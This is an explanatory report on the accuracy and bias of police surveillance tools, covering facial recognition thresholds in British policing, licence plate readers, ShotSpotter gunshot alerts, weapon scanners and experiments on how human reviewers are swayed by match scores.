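The test pictures were good. All the faces were in focus, most looked straight at the camera, and the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. When 28 searches gave odd results, the testers marked the eye positions by hand and ran the searches again, which police operators can also do. Police often have much worse pictures. Inspectors who examined retrospective searches in England and Wales in 2026 found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

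Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested how poor image quality affects each error rate. They generated 50,000 synthetic faces, repeatedly drew small databases of 167 from them, and searched each database with 167 probe images, about half of which showed faces in the database. In separate runs, they gradually changed the contrast, brightness, motion blur, resolution or angle of the probe images. They used the open-source recogniser ArcFace with the same threshold throughout.

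Misses rose as picture quality fell, most sharply with blur and low resolution. False positives generally fell and were most common when pictures were close to their original quality, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many. This is probably because blur removes both the detail that identifies the right person and the detail that makes two strangers look alike to the software, so the scores for both fall below the threshold. At their worst, misses were about 20 times as frequent as false positives.

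Black women tended to have the most false positives, and Black and Asian women had the most misses. As image quality worsened, the gap in false positives narrowed and the gap in misses widened.

Cuellar and colleagues warn that false positives are most likely with pictures that look ideal, when investigators have least reason to doubt the result. The warning is useful for sharp photographs, but it should not reassure anyone who searches with blurred ones, because the experiment kept the threshold fixed. An agency that gets too few results from poor pictures can lower its threshold, and one that uses no threshold will get a full list of candidates however bad the picture is.

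The set-up was also easier than a police search. The database was tiny, and each probe image that had a match in the database was an altered copy of that match, so the software never had to match two different photographs of the same person.

The size of the database is a bigger problem for anyone using published error rates. Cuellar and colleagues argue that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They quote false positive and false negative rates of 0.0001 and 0.06 per cent from a 2019 NIST test, compared with 0.1 and 7.5 per cent for fingerprint comparison. But the NIST test compared one picture with one other picture, while a search of the Police National Database makes about 19 million comparisons. At a false positive rate of 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, each search would return about 19 strangers on average.

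The same reasoning applies to the Cognitec results, which come from a database about a hundredth the size of the national one. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a list ten times as long has about ten times the FPIR, as long as FPIR is small. By that rule, the 0.2 per cent at 0.85 would become roughly 20 per cent with 19 million images. At 0.80 the rule gives an impossible figure of more than 100 per cent, but this still suggests that most non-mated searches with good pictures would return somebody.

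These figures are rough, partly because the national database does not have equal numbers of each group. If its images follow the arrest figures, it holds around 13 million pictures of white men, more than 400 times as many as the test database, and about 190,000 pictures of Black women, about six times as many. The number of potential look-alikes would then increase much more for white men, so the gap between groups could be narrower in real searches than in the test. The laboratory notes that the make-up of a database affects the differences between groups.

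The review of Scottish searches found that a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The volunteers' reference pictures, by contrast, met the police standard and all came from the same 2022 project as the probes, so the software did not have to recognise anyone from a photograph taken ten years earlier.

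Finally, the laboratory tested the algorithm without the people who review its results. Those reviewers should reject most strangers, so the precision of the matches they confirm could be higher than in the table above. But they may also confirm a look-alike or reject the right person. The inspectors found that some investigators acted on a potential match without making enough further enquiries, and some did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence.

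### The threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered

British police chiefs had to choose a threshold while much of this was still uncertain. In 2022, a year after an upgrade to the database's search software, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between ethnic groups. The chiefs learned of the National Physical Laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold.

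The share of searches with a potential match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and the council reversed the change the following month. At about 25,000 searches a month, the fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches each month with any candidate to examine.

In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the council accepts that the higher threshold greatly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender. The documents also record forces' complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Police could argue that missing a suspect does lasting harm to an investigation, while a trained operator can reject a false candidate within minutes. The Home Office also relies on trained operators to reject false candidates, and says that police reissued their training and guidance in response to the findings.

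That argument depends on how many of the lost results were correct matches. The percentages alone don't show this, because a "potential match" may be right or wrong. The laboratory's figures don't show it either, because at its overall error rates no two thresholds in the table would give 56 and 14 per cent, whatever share of searches is mated. Even if every result at the higher threshold were correct, a TPIR of 91.9 per cent would mean that about 15 per cent of searches were mated. For 56 per cent of searches to produce a potential match at the lower threshold, the system would then have to return a stranger in nearly half of the non-mated searches. The overall false positive rate in the test was 32.6 per cent even at 0.70, the lowest threshold in the table.

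Two explanations are plausible, and both may be true. The national database is much larger than the test database, so the lower threshold may have let through far more false matches than it did in the test. If so, most of the lost "leads" were false. Many real probe images may also be so poor that even correct matches score badly, in which case the higher threshold removed a lot of correct matches too. The experiment with synthetic faces makes this second explanation credible, and if it is right, the forces' complaint was at least partly justified. To find out, police would have to count the correct and false matches at both settings in a sample of searches with known outcomes.

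By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. It leaves out people whom police questioned and then ruled out, and a person whom police wrongly suspect may never learn that a face search was the reason. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the officials who oversee forces, said that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

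Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. That is fair if the lost results mostly showed strangers, but losing many results that showed offenders would be more than an inconvenience.

The Home Office and the council refuse to name the threshold, but it can be roughly estimated from the laboratory's table. The Home Office puts the true positive identification rate at over 99 per cent. In the laboratory's test, that rate was 97.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.80, so the setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. Thresholds in that range gave a false positive identification rate of at least 2.7 per cent overall and about 10 per cent or more for Black women. The Home Office's summary describes this as a greater likelihood of wrongly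 including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias about a week before the report came out, more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

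### The replacement algorithm

The trade-off between leads and fairness was partly due to old software. Cognitec told Biometric Update that it had released several upgrades since the version police use, and that these had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers, numbers of searches and filler database size.

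Idemia's software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 mated searches, where the person was in the database. Those correct matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922. In non-mated searches, where the person was not in the database, the top-ranked candidates scored between 1,077 and 3,051. Any threshold between these ranges, such as 3,500, therefore gives a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100 per cent and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of zero for every group.

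At a threshold of 2,010, below the gap, the system returned a stranger in 5 per cent of non-mated searches overall, with rates of 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women. The differences by ethnicity at that setting were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. At 7,727, above the gap, there were no false matches, but TPIR was 90.2 per cent for Black women and 98.3 per cent for Asian men, and the differences were statistically significant.

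The result shows that a force with good pictures need not accept Cognitec's trade-off. It is less certain that the gap would remain in police work. The closest stranger will often score higher in a database of 19 million than in one of 180,000, and a blurred picture can lower the score of a correct match. Both effects narrow the gap. If the two ranges of scores overlap in practice, someone will again have to choose a threshold that produces errors.

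The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and will monitor accuracy and fairness in use. Police may then change the settings nationally as a matter of operational policy. They could therefore repeat the 2024 reversal, although better software should make that less tempting.

### Thresholds on the street

Live recognition needs a much lower FPIR, because almost everyone who walks past the cameras is not on the watchlist. The College of Policing's guidance suggests fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 passers-by in most operations. An FPIR of 2.7 per cent, which an operator might tolerate in a retrospective search, would give 540 false alerts in a crowd of 20,000.

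The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's live software on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Volunteers had walked through the cameras' view about ten times each, among the public. The laboratory ran the recordings against a watchlist of 180,000 faces, then scaled down the false alert rates to estimate what they would be with smaller, more realistic lists.

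| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts, watchlist of 18,000 | False alerts, watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | fewer than 1 in 100,000 |

A force can cut false alerts by shortening its watchlist as well as by raising the threshold. Shortening the list does not make the system any worse at spotting the people still on it. At a threshold of 50, the false alert rate for Black women would be about 1 in 370 with a list of 18,000, which fails the College's guideline, but about 1 in 3,700 with a list of 1,800. By the report's standard, the same software at the same threshold is unfair with the longer list and fair with the shorter one.

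The report also judges the software fair at a threshold of 55, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of fairness, because there were only seven false alerts at that threshold, involving three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man). With so few alerts, the test could have detected only a very large difference. At 45, with 48 false alerts, the rate against the full list of 180,000 was 3.52 per cent for Black subjects and 0.12 per cent for white subjects.

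Street conditions also made a difference. TPIR at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider spread than between demographic groups. Some of this variation may reflect who took part, since more Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly Circus day.

A low FPIR can still leave a noticeable share of alerts wrong. Bot Mutiny also describes a trial in Western Australia in which police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts. That is one incorrect alert for about every 153,000 faces scanned. The error rate would be far higher as a share of alerts, which is the rate that matters to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

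The Metropolitan Police set a minimum threshold of 0.64 for the Ilford deployment described earlier. Both the Met and South Wales Police relied on the National Physical Laboratory's (2023) test of NEC's NeoFace algorithm, so a threshold of 0.64 should mean the same in Cardiff as in London if both forces run the same version. According to a summary from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, NeoFace has live settings with no statistically significant difference between groups.

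Corsight's threshold of 55 is on a different scale. The laboratory says "some operational deployments" have used 55, but does not name the forces. Comparing the forces would require each one's TPIR and FPIR at its own threshold, with watchlists of the same length.

According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, and the regulator was still working with the force to ensure it addressed them.

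## Licence plate, gunshot and weapon alerts

Licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and weapon detectors send officers an alert about a plate, a sound or an object instead of a list of faces to compare. A vendor's advertised accuracy figure may not measure precision (the share of alerts that are correct), so it can be true even when most alerts are wrong.

### Licence plate readers

A plate reader photographs a passing car, converts the plate into text and compares the text with a hot list of plates that police are looking for. In Los Angeles, a match brings up an alert on the patrol car's computer. Department policy tells officers to try to verify the match before they stop anyone, but the alert doesn't immediately show why the plate is on the list. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), from the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General,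 describes these alerts in detail but mentions no confidence score for the plate reading.

A licence plate alert can be wrong because the software misread a letter, a digit or the state name. Even if the software read the plate correctly, the alert can be wrong because the hot-list entry is out of date or was never accurate.

Flock Safety, which supplies police across the United States, has at various times claimed accuracy of between 93 and 99 per cent, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The police department in that town, Roseville, reports that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles in 2023 and 2024 were misreads. Precision was therefore 29 per cent at most, and lower if any of the correctly read plates belonged to cars police no longer wanted.

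Flock and Roseville could both be right, because reading accuracy is a share of all plates read, while Roseville's figure is a share of alerts. Suppose cameras read 10 million plates, 100 of them on wanted cars, and get 99 per cent right. They correctly flag 99 of the wanted cars but misread about 100,000 plates. If one misread in 400 matches the hot list, they also produce 250 false alerts, so only 28 per cent of alerts are correct. A misread can be much more likely to match the list than a passing car is to be wanted, because a statewide list probably includes many plates that thieves have thrown away or that are on cars nobody is driving.

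Los Angeles police cameras read more than 210 million plates in August and September 2025. At 99 per cent accuracy, about 2.1 million of those readings would have been wrong. Plate readers can also get the state wrong, which matters because two states can issue the same characters. EFF cites a study in which this happened on one plate in ten.

Roseville police say none of their misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the picture with the hot-list entry and asks the agency that made the entry whether it still wants the car. An officer must then see the physical plate and read it back to the dispatcher. If police follow these steps every time, the main harm from low precision is wasted police time.

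Officers have sometimes acted on a plate reader's alert before checking it. In February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate, and officers detained a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). The officers realised their mistake several minutes later. CBS News has verified more than a dozen wrongful stops involving plate readers. In one that EFF describes, police in Atherton, California, made a man lie on his stomach at gunpoint because the software had mistaken an H for an M. A confidence score for each character might have warned the officers of the error, but they could also have found it by looking at the plate.

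### Correct readings of wrong entries

Such a figure would not have helped with the errors that the Inspector General found in Los Angeles. During the two months under review, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate readings, but further investigation showed that the cars had never been stolen or had already been recovered. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles, so the mistaken alerts made up nearly a third of the 498 total.

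That share is only a rough guide to precision. The police software lets officers record only one outcome and enters "no action taken" if they choose nothing, which accounts for 4,575 of the alerts. It records no outcomes for the cameras on car roofs. The Inspector General warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

The two kinds of error combine as follows:

probability that police want the car = probability that the reading is right × probability that a correctly read entry is valid

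If the software gives a reading 99 per cent confidence but a third of the matching entries are invalid, the probability that an alert is correct is 66 per cent. Perfect plate reading would raise it only to 67 per cent. The image of the plate doesn't show whether an entry is still valid, which depends on whether someone has kept the list up to date. In California's statewide database, an entry stays until the agency that made it removes it. Entries that Los Angeles police add by hand to their own list expire after three days.

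Press reports attributed the 161 alerts to the wrong company. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* linked them to Flock's hot-list feature, and 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that the police let their Flock contract expire partly because of such cases. But the outcomes in the audit came from Axon cameras inside police cars. Replacing either company's cameras would not remove old entries from the list.

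One arrest followed both an incomplete database entry and an incomplete plate reading. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes a writer who was driving a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. The middle digits on these plates are smaller than the other characters. Police were looking for 34 03 DTM, a plate allegedly stolen from a dealer in Los Angeles, but whoever entered it into Flock's system had typed only the large characters, 34 DTM. Flock's software also ignored the small digits on the Range Rover's plate, so the two entries matched and the system began alerting local police as the car travelled around town. Police tracked the writer down and made an arrest. The software had read all five large characters correctly, so a high confidence score would have made the mistaken alert look more reliable.

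### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector made by the American company SoundThinking, uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood. When several of them pick up a loud bang, software estimates where it came from by comparing when and from what direction the sound reached each one. The software filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire. An employee then listens to the rest, looks at the sound waves on a screen and decides whether to alert the police, ideally within 60 seconds of the shot.

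According to the New York City Comptroller's June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the police receive a location, the number of shots, and whether there seem to have been several shooters or an automatic weapon. The audit's description of the alert includes no confidence figure. The officer gets the same alert whether the employee was almost certain or hesitated between a gun and a firework. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told the Associated Press that the time limit makes mistakes more likely.

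SoundThinking advertises an accuracy of 97 per cent and, in its *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. It hired a consulting firm, Edgeworth Economics, to check its figures. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) put accuracy at 97.63 per cent for 2022, when SoundThinking sent out 270,367 alerts. Customers reported that about 970 of those alerts (0.36 per cent) involved no gunfire.

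These calculations treat an alert as correct unless a customer reports an error and SoundThinking's own review agrees. An officer who finds an empty street usually cannot tell whether someone fired a gun there, and so has no error to report. A missed shooting is easier to notice, because it can leave a victim or prompt an emergency call.

Edgeworth tested whether customers who seldom report errors were distorting the result. It recalculated accuracy as if these customers had reported as often as the customer at the 10th percentile and every extra report had been a real error. Accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. But about nine in ten customers report more often than that, so the test used a low standard. It also could not detect a problem that affects nearly all customers, such as officers not reporting alerts when they find nothing.

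City auditors based their analyses of gunshot alerts on what police found at the scene. The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). New York's auditors looked most closely at June 2023.

| Source | What it counts | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Economics, all customers, 2022 | Alerts that customers reported as false | about 970 of 270,367 | 0.36% |
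| New York City Comptroller, June 2023 | Alerts that police judged unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 of 940 | 5% |
| New York City Comptroller, June 2023 | Alerts for which police found evidence of a shooting | 122 of 940 | 13% |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2020–21 | Alerts that led to a report of a gun-related crime | 4,556 of 50,176 | 9.1% |

Excluding the 8,346 Chicago alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9 per cent. Excluding instead the alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, of which there were up to 8,379, would have a similar effect. In New York, the confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent over the eight months that the auditors sampled.

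### Missing evidence and false alerts

SoundThinking (2024) argued in reply to the New York audit that a shooting may have occurred even when police find no evidence of it. Revolvers do not eject shell casings, and a gunman who fires from a car may drive off with the casings inside. Victims and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk to police, and cameras do not cover every street. The lack of an emergency call also proves little, since a New York police report had estimated that residents fail to report 75 to 80 per cent of shots. The company attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts in which, it said, even an untrained listener could hear gunfire.

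The police agreed with the company that confirmed shootings are a poor measure of the system's performance. They said detectives may confirm a shooting later, but the department did not track such changes, so the auditors could not test this claim.

The company is right that an unconfirmed alert may be a real shooting, but an alert that nobody has reported as false may still be false, which weakens the company's own claim. In New York in June 2023, police could not classify 771 of the 940 alerts. If all 771 were false, precision was 13 per cent, and if all were real, it was 95 per cent. Counting only the 169 alerts that police classified gives 72 per cent, but those alerts are unlikely to be typical, because an alert is easier to classify when there is a victim or a burnt-out firecracker on the pavement.

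Even by the most favourable of these figures, 5 per cent of alerts were false, ten times the rate SoundThinking advertises. The data cover only one month in one city, and officers may sometimes mistake gunfire for fireworks. Still, the company's main objection does not apply, because the comparison counts as false only the alerts that police positively judged unfounded.

The auditors' counts of confirmed alerts can also be too high. Chicago's figure includes illegal gun possession, so if officers responding to a false alert stopped someone nearby and found a gun, the alert could count as a success. New York accepted an emergency call about a shooting as confirmation, although the caller may have mistaken a firework for a gunshot after the microphones picked up the same sound.

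Independent testers could narrow the range by firing guns and setting off fireworks at times known only to them, then counting the misses and false alerts. They could also listen to a random sample of unconfirmed recordings, since the company chose the recordings it sent to the Comptroller. The law review article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that SoundThinking has largely skipped the validation tests and error-rate analysis that forensic methods need, and that its accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis.

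### A performance target that rewards false alerts

New York's contract with the company also left out false alerts. Under it, ShotSpotter had to reach 90 per cent on this measure:

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

A false alert increases both the numerator and the denominator, so it raises the percentage. In Manhattan in March 2022, the system sent 107 alerts, missed 11 shootings and wrongly dismissed 4, which gives 88 per cent. Another 28 alerts would have raised this to 90 per cent even if all of them had been false. The New York City Comptroller's office later wrote that the contract gives the company "a significant incentive to over-report" and declined to register a renewal (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*).

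The police already had the figures needed for a better measure. Brooklyn Defenders, a public defence organisation that obtained the department's data, found that police had tracked the outcomes of alerts since 2015 but had not made them public for nine years. When the Comptroller recommended publishing them, the department said that people unfamiliar with the data might misinterpret them.

A city might accept low precision if the correct alerts save lives. Nobody made an emergency call about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, so without ShotSpotter police might not have learned of them in time. Officers also reached the scene 1 minute and 38 seconds faster on average after an alert than after an emergency call about shots outdoors. According to TribLive, the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) found that the system made responses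 there about 63 per cent faster but had not led to a surge in arrests or a significant fall in gun incidents.

However, New York officers spent about 427 hours that June on alerts that were unfounded or that they could not confirm, or twice that if they went in pairs. Alerts may also affect how police treat a neighbourhood long after a particular alert. The Chicago Inspector General found 1,366 reports of police stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert in the data. In a sample of 72, many referred to how often alerts occurred in the area. If most of those earlier alerts were false, officers were relying on a record of gunfire that mostly had not happened, but the available data do not show how many were false.

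Chicago has been without the gunshot detection system for two years. On 18 November 2026, its city council voted 43 to 7 to have a gunshot detection contract finalised within 30 days, according to SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology*.

### Weapon scanners and the Evolv case

A claim that a scanner rarely misses weapons means little without its false alarm rate, because a scanner that flagged everyone would never miss a weapon.

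Evolv Technologies sells a scanner called Express to schools and other venues. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused the company of making false claims about how well Express detects weapons and ignores harmless personal items. Evolv had also claimed that Express did this more accurately and cheaply than a metal detector, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the FTC alleged the scanners had missed many weapons, including a knife.

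These were allegations, and Evolv settled. The proposed order would ban it from making unsupported claims about its ability to detect weapons and would let certain schools cancel their contracts. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first count as covering both false and unsubstantiated claims. So a vendor can break the rule by advertising any confidence figure it has never properly tested, even if nobody can show what the true figure is. But a vendor can also comply by advertising no figure, and then schools would know no more than before.

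### The alert in Baltimore County

Omnilert's software scans footage from ordinary security cameras for guns. Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland run it on about 9,500 cameras under a three-year contract worth $2.6 million. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by the state's Inspector General for Education. Reviewers in the school system's security office look at each image and either cancel the alert or validate it and notify police.

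On 20 October 2025 the system flagged Taki Allen, a student sitting outside Kenwood High School. He was holding a bag of crisps. School officials gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Reviewers look at the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
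| 7:23 pm | Police arrive in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The officers drew their guns and searched Allen. Human review had reached the right result within two minutes, but the people who acted on the alert did not receive it.

The principal had received the alert as a text message with a link to the video, and paused the video to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The alert had flagged a possible object in a video, but the report to police described a person with a weapon. The officers' decision to draw their guns makes more sense as a response to that report than to an automated alert that reviewers had already rejected.

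The accounts of the alert mention no confidence score. Even a low score might not have changed much, since the principal had already seen the image and still thought it worth reporting. A better reason to wait for the reviewers would have been that fewer than one in a hundred past alerts had needed police.

An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun, while the investigators concluded that the cause was the position and angle of Allen's hand. The investigators also found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because face recognition algorithms can have very different error rates for different groups without using race as an input. Allen's grandfather believes that racial bias played a part, and he also questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if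 Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white. Testing the software on images of people with different skin tones could help show whether it is biased, but not whether the principal would have acted differently.

The Inspector General recommended that the schools reconsider how many people receive each alert. Fifteen people had received this one, ten of them in the police department. The Inspector General also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format.

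## Experiments on how people use match scores

In most police searches, a person makes the final decision on whether two faces match, so the effect of a score depends on how that person uses it. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and check it too little. People can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that is right. Experiments on face matching have found both errors, sometimes in the same participants.

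### Random scores beside innocent faces

The experiment closest to police use of a candidate list comes from Towson University in Maryland. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the American public to act as face examiners in an online test. Each participant saw a surveillance picture of an armed robber and three candidates whom a face recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers had actually picked three similar-looking and presumably innocent men from public photographs. They gave the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, assigned at random. Participants rated each man's likeness to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one as the culprit or answered "none of them".

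| Score on screen | Mean likeness rating | Share of the 110 people who chose someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces seemed to participants but had no visible effect on whom they accused. Participants knew that the score was supposed to measure similarity, so some may have used it when judging similarity but relied on the faces when naming a culprit. The sample may also have been too small to reveal a modest effect on choices. With only 110 choices, the true share for the top-scoring man could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 43 per cent.

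Three-quarters of the participants picked an innocent man, but no comparison group saw the same faces without scores. The experiment therefore could not test whether scores make people more willing to choose somebody, which may be the greater danger when the culprit is not in the database. The culprit was also never among the candidates, so the results don't show whether a high score beside the right face would have helped.

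None of the participants were professional face examiners, and many paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes judging six simple statements about what they had just seen. Stewart and Kukucka argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it is. They add that real systems return longer lists and closer look-alikes, which should allow more bias.

In a second task, the same people saw a short note about each candidate instead of a score. Of the 84 who chose someone, 51 per cent chose the man with past convictions for similar crimes, 26 per cent chose a man who was described as being in prison at the time, and 23 per cent chose a man who had served in the Coast Guard. A criminal record therefore influenced people's choices, although the numbers in the score task had not. But most participants were white, and the faces were Black in this task and white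 in the score task. People find faces of another race harder to compare, which may have made participants more open to suggestion.

In the score task, the man with 98 always came first and the man with 84 always came last, so participants may have responded to the order as well as the number. Order alone can influence experts. In a 2012 study, Dror and colleagues ran unknown fingerprints through an automated search system and shuffled the results before examiners saw them. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. A police agency that hid the scores but kept the ranking might therefore remove only part of the bias.

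### How well people do without a score

People make many mistakes on candidate lists even without a score or ranking to mislead them. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) searched more than a million Australian passport photographs with software from Cognitec, which made the British police database's algorithm. For each probe image, the software picked the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of these faces with an older photograph of the person in the probe image. They put the faces in random order and gave participants 18 seconds to choose one or none.

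| Participants | Number | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review applications | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, yet did no better than untrained people. Years of service made no difference in either professional group. Individual accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, so an agency's results could depend heavily on who was on duty.

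The specialists did better because they chose the wrong person less often. They were as likely as everyone else to miss the right person. There were only seven specialists, and the study's results do not show whether their advantage came from training, natural ability or working alongside other specialists.

These figures are not police error rates. Police can take much longer than 18 seconds, and the adults' photographs were almost ten years apart on average. But passport photographs are much clearer than most CCTV stills, and many police lists have more than eight faces. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, cite a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors with longer lists.

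### Showing a verdict

Most experiments on automation bias in face matching have used a simpler task, in which people see one pair of photographs and a label of "same" or "different". In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) gave participants labels that were right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong.

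Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied why this happens. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw a verdict attributed to a computer, some saw one attributed to a person, and a control group saw none. The verdicts were right half the time. Each test had two versions with opposite verdicts, so the researchers could compare how people judged the same pair under each.

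| Label on the pair | Matching pairs judged "same" | Non-matching pairs judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| No label | 70% | 19% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

A wrong label could have made people look less carefully at the faces, or it could have changed how much resemblance they required. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two with these measures:

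d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of matching pairs that someone calls "same", and F is the share of non-matching pairs that they call "same". The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. A lower c means they require less resemblance to answer "same".

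With a "different" label, the volunteers' ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones (d′) was 1.38, and their threshold for judging two faces to be the same person (c) was 0.27. With a "same" label, d′ was 1.24, a difference within the margin of error, but c fell to 0.05. The volunteers apparently still examined the faces but needed less evidence to judge them a match. The shift was large enough to change some answers from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person".

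Labels from a supposed human reviewer had almost exactly the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement. This implies that in the British system of two checks, the second check is not fully independent of the first if the investigating officer knows what the operator decided.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked. Blurred or partly hidden faces in police pictures are also harder to see and might have a similar effect, but the study did not test them.

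### Adding a score to the verdict

A verdict alone doesn't show how close the software came to giving the opposite answer. In principle, users could use a score to decide when to rely on the software and when to rely on their own judgment. Carragher and Hancock tested this at the University of Stirling in Scotland. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with help from a simulated system, which was right on 82 of them. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another also saw a score, as in "0.75 (same)", and knew that the system answered "same" at 0.50 or above.

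Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 83.5 per cent when participants saw only the system's verdict, and from 76.2 to 86.6 per cent when they also saw its score. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. The researchers had given the system's two wrong answers scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than the scores of any correct answers, so an attentive user could have treated them as warnings. But participants could only answer "same" or "different", so the experiment could not record changes in their confidence.

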